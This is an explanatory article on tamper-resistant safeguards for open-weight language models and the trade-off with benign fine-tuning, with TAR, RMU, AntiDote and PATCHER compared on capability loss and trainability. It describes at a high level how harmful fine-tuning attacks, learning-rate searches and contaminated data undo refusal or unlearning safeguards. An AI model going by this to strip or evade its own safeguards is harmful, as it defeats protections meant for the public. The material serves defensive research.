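# The trade-off between tamper resistance and benign fine-tunability in open-weight language models

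## What tamper resistance asks of a model that others will adapt

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Developers build in safeguards against harmful use, such as training the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but anyone who has the weights can try to train the safeguards away. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. Researchers have proposed many ways to increase it, but most have the same problem, which is that harmless users also change the weights, with much the same tools.

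The developer of an open-weight model has to rely mostly on protections built into the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off any filter outside the model, that nobody can monitor use centrally, and that no one can recall copies already downloaded.

### How and why people adapt open models

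*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of leading open language models by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. About three quarters were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which run on modest hardware. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and a large company may download a model only once. Still, people clearly build on what they download. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models of all kinds on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards number in the thousands, according to Casper and colleagues, so they are probably a small minority.

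Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of examples. The user computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the example, and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ updates and $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ for the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate $\eta$ scales each update, also called a training step. If the learning rate is too low, the model barely changes even after hundreds of steps, and if it is too high, the updates overshoot and can wreck the model. The highest usable rate depends on curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends around the current weights. A higher rate can also reduce the number of steps needed. In one comparison in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control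 for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), raising the learning rate tenfold cut the number of steps needed to bring back removed knowledge to about a fifth. A claim that a model resists 500 steps of training therefore means little unless it also gives the learning rate.

Users can adapt a model with less computation than updating every weight requires. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added matrix product, so adapting a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, a 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from about 140 gigabytes to 35. Model merging combines the weights, or weight changes, of several models without further training. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025)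 estimated the share of 2025 downloads for each kind of model among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, including image and speech models. Quantized models accounted for 12.2%, models adapted with LoRA and similar methods for 8.8%, and merged models for 1.3%.

A Swiss hospital's experience shows why an organization would fine-tune a model itself. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026) describes using models to draft discharge notes in German at the Cantonal Hospital Aarau. Because of privacy law, the researchers kept all the work on the hospital's own machines, where they ran 4-bit models on two graphics cards. They fine-tuned Mixtral 8×7B with a form of LoRA that works on quantized models, using between 1,028 and 1,920 of the hospital's own cases for each of three kinds of admission. Nine physicians,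 who did not know which model had written each note, gave the fine-tuned model's notes a median of 33 points out of 45. The same model without fine-tuning scored 28 with instructions alone and 32 with four example notes in the prompt, and the much larger Mixtral 8×22B scored 30 with examples. The physicians agreed poorly with one another, so the gap between 32 and 33 may not be meaningful, but the fine-tuned model also ranked first in automatic comparisons with the doctors' own notes.

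Other hospitals are in a similar position to Aarau. At Lausanne University Hospital, according to *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, regulations ruled out external services for patient data, and limited computing power narrowed the choice to open models of 1 to 24 billion parameters. A systematic review, *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, adds cost, latency and auditability to the reasons for adapting models in-house. A clinic like these, fine-tuning a downloaded model on about 1,500 of its own records, is a good test for any tamper-resistant safeguard because its staff have no objection to the safeguard but need the training to work.

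### Three kinds of safeguard

The most familiar safeguard is trained refusal, in which the developer trains a finished model to decline harmful requests. The knowledge needed to answer them largely stays in the weights. The developer can also try to remove that knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. To do this, the developer trains the model further to make it fail on a hazardous subject while trying to preserve its other abilities. Or the developer can filter the hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

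Refusal and withheld knowledge are measured differently. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the adversarial training method TAR, measures refusal by how often harmful requests get through. For withheld knowledge, it uses two scores. Forget accuracy is the score on what the model should not know, tested with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity from the WMDP benchmark. It should fall towards 25%, the score expected from guessing. Retain accuracy is the score on what the model should still know, tested with the other subjects in MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects.

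To undo refusal training, an attacker only has to change how the model responds to requests, but to undo filtering they have to teach it the missing subject, which takes suitable data as well as training steps. One would therefore expect filtered models to resist tampering longest, although Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that missing information by itself guarantees slow relearning. For the clinic, the risk is that removing or filtering out biosecurity knowledge could also remove some ordinary microbiology, whereas refusal training need not affect what the model knows about medicine.

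### The four immunization conditions

Rosati and colleagues (2024) set out what a defense against harmful fine-tuning should achieve in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. They assume an attacker who has the weights and enough harmful training data but cannot afford to train a language model from scratch. $M$ is the original model, $M^*$ is the defended or "immunized" one, and $\theta[t]$ is the weights after $t$ steps of fine-tuning. The function $f$ measures harmfulness, $g$ measures capability, and $\phi$ is the most harmfulness the developer will accept.

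**Resistance** comes in two strengths. Under strong resistance, no amount of harmful training gets the model past the threshold:

$$\forall t \in T,\quad f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi$$

Weak resistance lets the model cross the threshold eventually, provided that getting there takes more steps than the attacker can pay for. The paper's formula is

$$\max_t f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi$$

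which, read literally, is the strong condition over again. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, put the aim more clearly: the defender wants the smallest $t$ at which harmfulness exceeds $\phi$ to be as large as possible.

Weak resistance is the realistic target. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. For safeguards added after pretraining, they put the best resistance confirmed by outside testers at several hundred fine-tuning steps. They add that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars. How much protection such resistance gives depends on how hard the harmful data are to get.

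**Stability** concerns the model as downloaded, before anyone trains it further. On a reference set of harmless tasks it should perform about as well as the original:

$$g(M^*_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}}) - g(M_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx 0$$

**Generalization** is there because the developer cannot know which examples an attacker will use. A defense built only with $D_{\text{harm}}$ should also resist training on a separate set $D'_{\text{harm}}$:

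$$D_{\text{harm}},\, D'_{\text{harm}} \subset D_{\text{harmful}}, \qquad D_{\text{harm}} \cap D'_{\text{harm}} = \emptyset$$

The easier version uses data from one domain, such as toxic text, both to build the defense and to attack it. The harder version builds the defense on toxic text and tests it against training on data from another domain, such as answers to harmful questions.

**Trainability** is the condition the clinic cares about most. The defended model should learn a harmless dataset $D_{\text{ok}}$ as well as the undefended one, in a similar number of steps. Write $m^*(t_1)$ for the minimum of $g$ on that dataset that the defended model reaches with $t_1$ steps of training, and $m(t_2)$ for the minimum that the undefended model reaches with $t_2$ steps. The condition is then

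$$m^*(t_1) \approx m(t_2), \qquad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

Since the paper takes a minimum, $g$ has to be something like a loss, with lower values better. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the number of extra steps a user should have to accept. Suppose the undefended model learns the clinic's notes in 190 steps and $\epsilon$ is 20. A defended model passes if it gets there in 205 steps but fails if it needs 600, even if its notes end up just as good. The paper gives no number for $\epsilon$ or for "approximately equal", so two research groups can both report a trainable model while using quite different standards.

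Rosati and colleagues call trainability optional, because a defense that blocked all training would also block harmful training. They still highlight it because it has commercial and research value, and because without it, people who only want to do harmless training would come under strong social pressure to undo the defense.

The argument for keeping a defended model trainable deserves more weight than an optional condition suggests. People republish the models they modify, so if one frustrated user removes a defense to do legitimate work and uploads the result, anyone, including attackers, can download the unprotected version. Such a copy can reach many users: Longpre and colleagues found that just three organizations that mostly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. The purpose of the defense also matters. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish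 preventing accidental misuse from stopping motivated attackers. If the aim is to prevent accidental misuse, the defense mostly has to survive training by ordinary users, and one that prevents them from training at all doesn't serve that aim.

The immunization paper includes a small demonstration in which a defended model met some of the conditions but failed another. Llama 2 7B Chat was first trained to do badly at producing harmful answers, then subjected to harmful fine-tuning. After 75 steps, its harmfulness rating was 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as the original model's before any attack, and its loss on ordinary web text had held up. The model therefore showed some resistance and stability, but it could no longer learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured data. The paper presents this as an illustration, not as robust evidence. Its sample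 answers also show that by step 75 the defended model was responding to a harmful question with strings of disconnected words, so the low harmfulness rating reflected a loss of coherence.

### Why resistance alone is worthless

In the extreme case, a developer could overwrite a model's weights with random noise. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that such a model would count as strongly tamper-resistant. It would guess on every question about weapons, and an attacker without the budget for a full training run could not teach it the subject. But the model would be useless. It would fail stability, and it would also fail trainability because the clinic would have to teach it German before teaching it to write a discharge note.

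*Representation Noising* included a randomly initialized model as one of its controls. Before any attack, this model's harmfulness score was 0.00, lower than the real chat model's 0.05. After harmful fine-tuning it reached as much as 0.86, while the undefended chat model peaked at 0.74. According to the researchers, the random model had merely learned to mimic the harmful text. A harmfulness score can therefore make a broken model look safe before an attack and exaggerate its danger afterwards, so resistance scores should be reported alongside capability scores. Measuring capability only before fine-tuning would still not be enough for the clinic, because the defended Llama model in the immunization demonstration would have looked fine at that stage.

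### Three costs to a harmless user

The clinic would first notice capability loss, the drop in general benchmark scores that a defense causes before any fine-tuning. The downloaded model might confuse two infections or get a drug interaction wrong, most likely in subjects close to whatever the safeguard suppresses. Fine-tuning on 1,500 records probably would not fill these gaps in medical knowledge, since at Aarau it helped most with the structure and style of the notes. Casper and colleagues report that when a technique does withstand repeated rounds of fine-tuning, it tends to cause a major loss of general knowledge and fluency.

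The clinic discovers poor trainability only when it starts to train. The model scores well on every published benchmark, but its loss on the clinic's records falls too slowly, or training becomes unstable at the usual learning rate. Aarau's set for lower back pain had 1,494 cases, so a single pass at eight cases per step takes 187 steps. The best independently confirmed defense resisted tampering for several hundred steps. A defense that achieved this by slowing all training equally could use up the clinic's entire run before the model learned anything. The clinic could train for longer, but so could an attacker. The clinic could lose roughly the gain that Aarau got from fine-tuning, 5 points out of 45 over plain instructions, although putting example notes in the prompt recovered most of that gain on the physicians' scores.

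The clinic may never notice the third problem, safeguard erosion. Training goes well and the notes are good, but fine-tuning weakens the safeguard as a side effect. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on MedQA, a set of harmless medical exam questions. Afterwards the model answered 79% of such questions correctly and refused only 62% to 67% of harmful prompts. Unlike the other two problems, this one is not caused by the defense. It also occurs in ordinary models, and a safeguard that really resisted tampering should reduce it. It belongs with the other two because the clinic ends up responsible for a model less safe than the one it downloaded.

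Some released medical models show the same drift. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, gave the general model Qwen3-8B a safety score of 5.60 and its medical fine-tune 4.50. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that one medical version of Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of unsafe answers 59.6 percentage points higher than the model it started from. Another, Aloe-Beta, had a rate 35.8 points lower than its base model. Its developers had mixed safety examples in with the clinical ones, but its base model also gave unsafe answers 59.7% of the time, which left plenty of room to improve.

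## General capability lost to adversarial tamper-resistance training

Capability loss is the easiest drawback of tamper-resistance training to measure, and it is well documented for TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). When Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 8B Instruct, hazardous knowledge became much harder to restore, but the model's accuracy on other subjects fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

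### How TAR trains a model

Ordinary adversarial training trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Tamirisa and colleagues describe TAR as the same idea, except that the adversary changes the model's parameters instead of its inputs. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning a temporary copy of the model on hazardous text, then adjusts the real model so that a similar attack would achieve less.

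The process starts with an initial safeguard, which does not itself have to resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, the researchers used Random Mapping, a method they developed. At every layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called its hidden state. Random Mapping assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model to align its hidden states on hazardous text with these vectors. At the same time, the model continues ordinary training on harmless text.

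The adversarial phase then ran for 750 rounds. In each round, the developer simulated an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps. For biosecurity, there were six kinds of attack, with different texts and learning rates. At regular points during each attack, TAR computed a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that was not used to train the attacked copy. The loss is low when the attacked model's next-token predictions still have high entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is highest when the model assigns every token the same probability, which for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens gives $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$.

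Maximizing entropy, rather than loss, mattered a good deal. An earlier method, designed for smaller models of a different type, aimed to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then came back down. Maximizing entropy eventually kept the loss high for all 64 steps.

The other half of each round protects general ability. On harmless text $x$, TAR computes a retain loss for the real model, not the attacked copy:

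$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The second penalizes hidden states $h$ that drift away from those of $\theta_{G_0}$, the model with only its initial safeguard. The full objective adds the two losses, each with its own weight:

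$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The researchers set $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ to 1.0 throughout, and $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ to 4.0 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and 3.0 for chemical security. With weights of 4.0 and 1.0, a change that lowers the tamper-resistance loss by one unit reduces the total weighted loss as long as it raises the retain loss by less than four units.

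TAR approximates the gradient of the first term by computing it at the attacked weights and applying it to the original weights, because an exact gradient would require differentiating through 64 steps of training. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with this approximation still used eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

### Why the two gradients can conflict

Write $g_{\text{TR}}$ and $g_{\text{retain}}$ for the gradients of the two losses. Each round moves the weights by $-\eta(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, g_{\text{TR}} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, g_{\text{retain}})$, and for a small step this changes the retain loss by approximately

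$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} \approx -\eta\left(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; g_{\text{TR}} \cdot g_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \lVert g_{\text{retain}} \rVert^2\right)$$

The second term can only lower the retain loss. The first raises it when the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, because their dot product is then negative. If the gradients are equally long and both weights are 1.0, even exactly opposite gradients leave the retain loss unchanged. With $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ at 4.0, a milder conflict is enough to make the model worse on harmless text, since any angle above about 104 degrees raises the retain loss.

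The tamper-resistance and retain gradients should conflict most over knowledge close to the forbidden domain. The tamper-resistance gradient pushes the model to be unable to predict hazardous biology text even after fine-tuning on it, while the retain gradient pushes it to predict harmless text well. Passages on vaccines and dangerous viruses share much of their vocabulary and many of their facts, so the model probably relies on many of the same weights for both. Text about contract law has less in common with either.

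TAR's training data made this overlap larger than one might expect. The biosecurity forget set consisted of 7,558 passages that another language model had labeled as cellular biology and about 54,000 passages from a general biology dataset, with no weapons manuals. The retain set included 42,426 other biology passages from the same source as the 7,558 labeled passages. In effect, the researchers trained the model to resist learning a large part of ordinary biology while staying good at the rest, which could be a problem for a hospital.

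The published retain scores leave out the MMLU subjects related to the forbidden domain. TAR's biosecurity figure therefore measures damage only to more distant subjects, such as law or history. The damage within biology and medicine was probably greater.

### What Llama 3 8B lost

All figures in the table are percentages. The forget accuracies after attack are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two domains. Most of the attacks were 500 steps long. RMU is an unlearning method that disrupts a model's hidden states on hazardous text without simulating any attacks.

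| Domain | Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy before attack | Forget accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | Undefended | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
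| | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR lowered the model's retain accuracy by 12.6 percentage points for biosecurity, 11.7 for chemical security and 7.5 for cybersecurity. Because random guessing would score 25%, the biosecurity loss was almost 30% of the model's original score above chance.

For biosecurity, RMU lost only 1.5 points of retain accuracy, but after attack its forget accuracy rose back to 64.9%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. TAR lost 12.6 points of retain accuracy and held forget accuracy after attack to 35.2%. Compared with RMU, TAR therefore lost a further 11.1 points of general capability and reduced forget accuracy after attack by a further 29.7 points. That is a reduction of about 2.7 points for each extra point of capability lost. The same ratio was about 1.7 for chemical security and 2.2 for cybersecurity.

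These averages hide a sharp rise in the capability lost per point of resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues also trained a biosecurity model with $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ at 1.0 instead of 4.0. It had 62.5% retain accuracy, and 39.9% forget accuracy after attack. Compared with RMU, it lost 3.3 points of capability and gained 25.0 points of resistance. Raising $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 1.0 to 4.0 lost another 7.8 points of capability and added only 4.7 points of resistance. (The paper's caption puts this gain at nearly 10%, but the numbers in its table differ by 4.7.) RMU is a different method, so the comparison doesn't trace a single curve, and two settings of one weight are limited evidence. Still, TAR gained most of its resistance with little loss of capability, and a developer who cared about the clinic would have good reason to stop at 1.0.

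Varying the simulated attacks may increase resistance with less loss of capability. When the researchers added a kind of attack that had broken earlier versions, average forget accuracy after attack fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. That is about twice the improvement from quadrupling the weight, but the comparison does not include retain accuracy.

### Where the loss comes from

Much of the capability loss comes from the initial safeguard. Random Mapping alone lowered retain accuracy from 67.3% to 59.7% and offered little tamper resistance, with forget accuracy recovering to 61.6% after attack. The effect of the adversarial phase depended on its weight, $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$. At 1.0, retain accuracy rose to 62.5%, presumably because training on the retain loss repaired some of the harm, but at 4.0 it fell to 54.7%. One would expect this pattern if the tamper-resistance and retain gradients conflict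 only moderately, so that retain accuracy falls only when the tamper-resistance weight is high.

The researchers also tried the adversarial phase without Random Mapping. Retain accuracy was 62.5%, and forget accuracy after attack was 35.5%, almost the same as with the full method. But before any attack, the model answered 47.3% of the biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 28.1% for full TAR. This suggests that Random Mapping mainly makes the model safe before anyone attacks it. RMU lowered the pre-attack score nearly as much, to 31.2%, with a fifth of the capability loss. Since TAR can start from other safeguards, a less damaging first step such as RMU might reduce the overall capability loss. That combination would need testing, because the adversarial phase might behave differently from another starting point.

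After attackers trained this model on hazardous biology, its average score on the subject fell from 47.3% to 35.5%. According to Tamirisa and colleagues, this is part of a wider effect in which retain accuracy is also low where TAR keeps forget accuracy low after an attack. The model resists partly by breaking down, much like the defended Llama 2 that answered in strings of disconnected words.

Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because the attacker is the one left with a ruined model. They acknowledge, however, that harmless users would have to keep anything resembling the forget set out of their training data or end up with a poor model. That set contained so much ordinary biology that a medical school could ruin a model by accident when fine-tuning it on lecture notes. TAR's own test of harmless fine-tuning used economics texts, which avoid the problem because they don't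 resemble the forget set.

Two older defenses, MLAC and SOPHON, did worse when Tamirisa and colleagues adapted them to language models. Both were designed to obstruct later training in smaller models. In biosecurity, the adapted MLAC had 49.1% retain accuracy, and its forget accuracy still rose to 50.6% after attack. The adapted SOPHON kept forget accuracy after attack to 28.3%, but its retain accuracy was 27.2%, barely better than a random model's. Both methods might have performed better if their original developers had adapted them.

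### How firm the figures are

In *tamper-resistance* (2024), the code repository for TAR, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues announced on 14 October that the instruction-following retain data for their first public models contained a significant amount of forget-set material. Training on the retain loss had therefore taught the models some of what the tamper-resistance loss was meant to suppress, and users could obtain the hazardous knowledge through prompts alone. The researchers cleaned the data, retrained with the same settings, and no longer saw this weakness. They released the corrected model as TAR-Bio-v2. Evaluations that used the August 2024 model tested the version trained on contaminated data.

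Qi and colleagues also found that the outcome of a 1,000-step attack depended on the order of the attacker's examples. The original tests missed this because a software bug made them reuse orders already used in the defense's training. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the finding and averaged their revised results over several orders. Resistance was consistent up to 500 steps but varied after that. TAR was also less reliable against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the range of its simulated attacks.

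Measurements of tamper resistance are less certain than measurements of capability loss, because anyone can measure retain accuracy on the released model, while measured resistance depends on which attacks the testers tried. Rosati and colleagues found that none of the unlearning methods they tested could prevent a model from relearning biosecurity knowledge when they searched a wide enough range of learning rates. *TamperBench* (2026) has since tested TAR and other defenses against a common set of attacks.

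### The cost when the safeguard is refusal

TAR can also protect trained refusal. The simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful answers, and the tamper-resistance loss trains the model to still prefer refusal after the attack. This loss uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one of two answers. This phase took 100 rounds with $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ at 0.1, which isn't comparable to the 4.0 used for biosecurity because it multiplies a different loss.

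Training a model to keep refusing harmful requests after tampering reduced its general capability, even though refusal doesn't require removing any knowledge. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations on a scale up to 10, the resistant model scored 6.3, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, even after 100 extra steps of harmless training meant to restore its abilities. Averaged across five fine-tuning attacks, it still complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, 8.6 percentage points less than the ordinary model's 72.5%.

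The TAR model was also less safe before any tampering. Prompt attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time on it, compared with 14.7% on the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues say that they did not prioritize this measure and suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard. Most users will never tamper with the model, so this is the measure that matters most to them.

The paper calls TAR's MT-Bench score comparable to those of other defenses, but two of those defenses were built on different models. RepNoise (6.2) was built on Llama 2 7B and R2D2 (6.0) on Zephyr 7B, so their low scores may reflect weaker starting models. Representation Rerouting, the only other defense built on Llama 3 8B Instruct, still scored 8.0. Only 1.4% of attacks on it succeeded before tampering, but 84.8% succeeded afterwards, the highest rate in the group.

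### Successors that report smaller losses

Later researchers have tried to reduce both the computation TAR requires and the general capability it sacrifices. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a method that combines an unlearning loss with sharpness-aware minimization, which trains the model to withstand the most harmful small change to its weights without simulating a whole fine-tuning run. According to the survey, the method matches TAR's robustness with far less computation, but that result doesn't establish how much general capability the model loses.

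*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) goes after the gradient conflict directly. TAR lets the tamper-resistance gradient do its damage and relies on the retain loss to repair it. MUDMAN compares the unlearning gradient $g_u$ with the retain gradient $g_r$ weight by weight, and discards the unlearning update wherever their signs differ:

$$g_{\text{final}} = g_u \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[\,g_u\, g_r > 0\,\right]$$

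The factor $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where the two signs match and 0 elsewhere. Weights therefore move only in directions that also lower the retain loss, so a small enough step cannot raise it. The method takes its signs from a running average of retain gradients to avoid depending on a single batch of text. This guarantee depends on the quality of the retain data. Where hazardous and harmless knowledge depend on the same weights, the factor removes most of the unlearning update, and the model keeps the knowledge that the developer wanted to remove.

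*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) makes the strongest claim, a drop in performance of under 0.5%. The method trains a second network to act as the attacker, rather than fine-tuning a copy of the model in every round. This network takes the model's internal activations as input and produces a harmful LoRA update in a single pass. Training alternates between the attacker, which learns to make harmful answers more likely, and the defended model, which learns to prefer safe answers with the harmful update in place. A separate loss term for capability, computed without the update, combines ordinary training on general tasks (weighted 0.8) with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions (weighted 0.3).

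Sanyal and colleagues credit this separation for the small capability loss. But TAR also computes its retain loss on the unattacked model, so the separation is unlikely to explain the difference between TAR and AntiDote. Two other features of AntiDote seem more likely to help. It updates the model only through a small LoRA adapter, which limits how much the model can change, and it protects refusal without trying to erase knowledge of a subject.

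The evidence for the 0.5% is also weaker than it sounds. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned each defended model on a mix of 20% harmful data and 80% data from a benchmark, then tested it on that benchmark. Over four benchmarks, AntiDote averaged 66.4% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for a model with ordinary safety training, and gave harmful answers 6.3% of the time, compared with 15.2%. These are good results, but training on a benchmark before testing on it could hide earlier losses. TAR lost 10.6 points in its developers' own tests but averaged 65.3% here, less than a point below the ordinary model, so this test probably can't detect the kind of loss that the clinic would notice on the day it downloads the model. Part of the difference between TAR's two results may also come from using it here to protect refusal instead of removing knowledge.

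PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), simulates longer attacks than TAR. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then reuses that change for 1,000 steps of defensive training before simulating a new attack. The defensive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta, D_{\text{safe}}) + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}(\theta, D_{\text{safe}})$$

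where $D_{\text{safe}}$ contains safe responses to harmful prompts. The weight $\alpha$ plays a role similar to that of $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$, but both terms concern safety, and neither protects general knowledge. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1.0 steadily reduced the success of later attacks, while accuracy on grade-school maths after fine-tuning stayed stable over a wide range. At 1.0, training sometimes became unstable and left the model incoherent. The researchers settled on 0.5.

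After harmful fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 18.2% for PATCHER, 56.0% for a model with plain safety training, and 91.2% for TAR. The TAR result is somewhat suspect because the researchers retrained TAR with batches of 4 examples, while its developers had used 64. On Llama 3 8B, where the researchers used the official TAR model, TAR did better than plain safety training, at 80.8% against 90.7%, and PATCHER reached 56.4%.

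PATCHER's capability results are mixed. After fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset that also contained harmful examples, the PATCHER model scored 41.9% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% for plain safety training and 27.7% for TAR. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, TAR scored higher than PATCHER, 20.7% to 13.7%. Like AntiDote's, these scores were measured after fine-tuning, and the comparison doesn't include a model without safety training. The results suggest that PATCHER reduces general capability little more than plain safety training does, but they don't show how much either one reduces it.

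When the researchers fine-tuned the PATCHER model on maths by updating all its weights, it reached 29.6% accuracy. With LoRA at the same learning rate, it reached only 16.6% at rank 32 and 20.0% at rank 128. They suspect that a model trained to resist constrained changes to its weights also resists the small changes LoRA makes for harmless purposes. The defense may not be responsible for the whole drop, because LoRA often needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. The result would still concern a hospital with only two graphics cards, since it would probably use LoRA.

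## How well defended models learn permitted tasks

A defended model can keep all its benchmark scores and still be hard to train, so trainability needs its own test. Developers of several defenses have run one, and they generally report that the defended model can still learn harmless tasks. But most of these tests measure only final scores, so they show little about how many steps the training took or how often it failed. Both would matter to users with limited hardware, such as a clinic with two graphics cards.

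### What a fair test needs

The task should be one the model does badly before training. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends tasks on which training brings a large improvement, such as turning ordinary sentences into structured data. If a model already gets 80% of the answers right, a defense that seriously impairs learning might lower its final score by only a few points, which is easy to miss.

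An undefended copy of the model should go through the same training on the same data as the defended one. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a five-point gain in the defended model is good or poor.

Testers should also search for the best learning rate separately for each model, with the same number of trials. Even undefended models differ in the rates they tolerate. *Token Buncher* (2025), which proposes a defense against harmful reinforcement learning, trained several undefended models on harmful examples. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, Ministral 8B collapsed. Qwen2.5 3B did not collapse at that rate, but its accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 81% to 40%. If testers tune the rate only for the undefended model, they may blame the defense for damage caused by a poorly chosen rate. If they use one very low rate for both models, they may miss instability that appears at the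 rates people normally use.

Researchers already search training settings thoroughly when they test attacks. *TamperBench* runs 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack, and its attacks include fine-tuning on harmless data. However, it keeps the trial that makes the model most harmful without lowering general capability by more than 10%, and doesn't measure how well the model learned the harmless task. Testers could probably measure trainability with much the same software by keeping the trial in which the model learns the task best.

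The results should include the final score, the number of steps needed to reach a target score, and the share of runs that diverge, meaning that the loss shoots up and never recovers. Write $s(t, \eta)$ for the score after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, and $\tau$ for a target that the testers choose in advance. The steps needed at that rate are

$$T(\eta) = \min\{\,t : s(t, \eta) \ge \tau\,\}$$

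and the slowdown caused by the defense is

$$R = \frac{\min_\eta T_{\text{defended}}(\eta)}{\min_\eta T_{\text{undefended}}(\eta)}$$

A ratio of 1 means no slowdown. It is easier to compare across tasks than the tolerance $\epsilon$ in the trainability condition, because 20 extra steps matter a lot in a 100-step run and hardly at all in a 10,000-step run.

In an invented example, a clinic has 1,600 discharge notes and trains on eight at a time, so one pass takes 200 steps. It trains each model four times at each of five learning rates, and physicians score the resulting notes out of 45. The table shows the scores and step counts at each model's best learning rate.

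| Invented results | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 24 | 24 |
| Score after one pass (200 steps) | 31 | 26 |
| Steps to reach a score of 30 | 150 | 600 |
| Score after eight passes (1,600 steps) | 33 | 33 |
| Runs that diverged | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

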